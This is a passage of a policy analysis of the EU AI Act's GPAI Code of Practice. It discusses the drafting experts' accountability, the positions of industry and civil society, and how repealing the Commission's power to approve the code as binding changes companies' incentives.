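The people who wrote the GPAI Code were not accountable to voters. The AI Office did not pay them, and most of them worked at institutions outside the Union, mainly in the United States, Britain and Canada. Unlike the committees that write European standards, they did not need consensus and could adopt measures that most participants opposed. They also signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

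All of this is acceptable for people who write advice, but it would be a serious problem for people who write law, because citizens could neither vote them out nor find out how they reached their decisions. EU legislators also negotiate partly in private, but they have to vote on the result in public.

In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the Act raised a related objection. They protested to the Commission that the third draft made it optional to assess certain risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and they thought that the drafters were narrowing a law that Parliament had adopted. Partnership on AI found that the final text covered a wider range of risks, including those to fundamental rights. Marcelin and Apraxine report that the two co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the Act welcomed the final version as a compromise that had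 kept the core protections.

In a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security chapter call the code "a voluntary tool" and describe their chapter as one way of complying with part of the Act. They wrote for companies that would choose to follow the text, and their wording is sometimes less exact than a compulsory rule should be. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis of the second draft, found ambiguities that would leave the AI Office substantial discretion over enforcement. A company can avoid such ambiguity in a voluntary code by declining to sign, but if the code were binding, it would have to accept the AI Office's interpretation unless a court disagreed.

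Commission approval of the code would, however, have been a good answer to the complaint about the missing mandate, because the Commission itself would have been responsible for the text, after a vote by the member states. The voluntary code influences the largest AI developers without that safeguard. Parliament would still have had no say, but somebody would have been accountable for choices that the experts made alone.

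The experts' lack of a mandate is a strong reason not to make their text binding automatically, but a much weaker reason to oppose binding rules that the Commission has checked, amended and put to a vote.

### Who wanted the code to be binding

France argued most clearly for keeping the approval power, out of concern for national control rather than a wish to bind Meta. Ebers had warned against approving the third draft unchanged. Most participants argued about what the code should contain and how the Commission should enforce the Act, not about whether to approve the code.

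Industry associations mostly wanted lighter obligations. On the day the final text appeared, CCIA's European branch, whose members include Google and Meta, complained that the code still imposed "a disproportionate burden on AI providers" (CCIA Europe's *AI Act: EU's Final GPAI Code Imposes Disproportionate Burden* (2025)). Google still signed the code, but Meta did not.

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a paper by a trade association that represents over 56,000 businesses, appeared while the legislators were discussing the repeal. The association supported removing the compulsory template for monitoring high-risk systems, but did not mention the two powers to approve codes. It objected that the AI Office both drafts implementing acts and enforces them, and asked for the Office to become a fully independent body. It also wanted the legislators to delete Article 41, because it thought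 that common specifications would discourage investment in standards. These views suggest that the association would probably not have welcomed a code made binding by implementing act.

Civil society groups have focused on enforcement. According to Uuk, they urged EU leaders in November 2026 to support full enforcement of the Act. Better enforcement would also help meet the demand for equal treatment, because a company gains little from staying outside a code if the AI Office examines the company's methods thoroughly.

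### Whether the prospect of binding force hardened the bargaining

A company that expected the Commission to impose the code on everyone would have had good reason to fight over each measure, even if it never intended to sign. The experts might then have weakened the text to avoid a conflict, so the approval clause could have made the voluntary code weaker even though the power was never used. This is plausible, but there is hardly any public evidence that it happened.

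The companies and their associations publicly threatened not to sign. In May 2025 several trade associations warned in a joint statement, published by the internet service providers' association EuroISPA (2025), that without changes the code would create legal uncertainty and "deter participation", which would defeat its purpose. The threat made sense only because companies could refuse to sign. Under a binding code they could still have lobbied or sued, but they could not have opted out.

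The code's voluntary status therefore affected its text. The Commission needed well-known companies to sign for the code to look successful, and those companies knew it. They also had dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants met the chairs in large plenary sessions where few could speak. There was a sound reason for this access, since the companies know their models best and only they would have to carry out the measures. But it is difficult to tell which parts of the text reflect their knowledge and which are concessions they obtained.

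Google's retreat from fact-checking is the best evidence that companies promise less when a code is about to gain legal weight. But that case concerns a different law, and the Commission had already planned to give that code legal weight, whereas approval of the GPAI Code was only a possibility.

Comparing the two AI codes does not settle the question either. The experts wrote the whole GPAI Code while the approval power existed, and most of the labelling code after the Commission had proposed to give up the power. The labelling code then gained many more signatures, including Meta's. But it required less of most signatories, covered many more kinds of organisation and opened for signature shortly before the Commission could enforce the rules. Any of these differences could explain the extra signatures.

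### Incentives after the repeal

The repeal slightly strengthens companies in the next round of drafting, because they can threaten to walk away without risking that the Commission will later approve the code. A company that does not intend to sign also has less reason to take part, so the experts may hear less from the firms whose business the code fits worst.

If approval could have bound outsiders, signatories have also lost the chance that the Commission will extend an adequate code to their competitors. A company that spends heavily on the code's measures may therefore press for new legislation, or for less demanding measures at the next review.

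The threat of common rules still gives companies a reason to help produce an adequate code, because the Commission could respond to a bad one by writing rules without them. The threat does not give an individual company much reason to sign, since the Commission cannot call a code inadequate merely because Meta refuses to sign it. To encourage signing, the Commission has to rely on closer scrutiny of companies that refuse. If it treats Meta's methods as leniently as it would treat a signatory's, other companies will have little reason to sign the next version.
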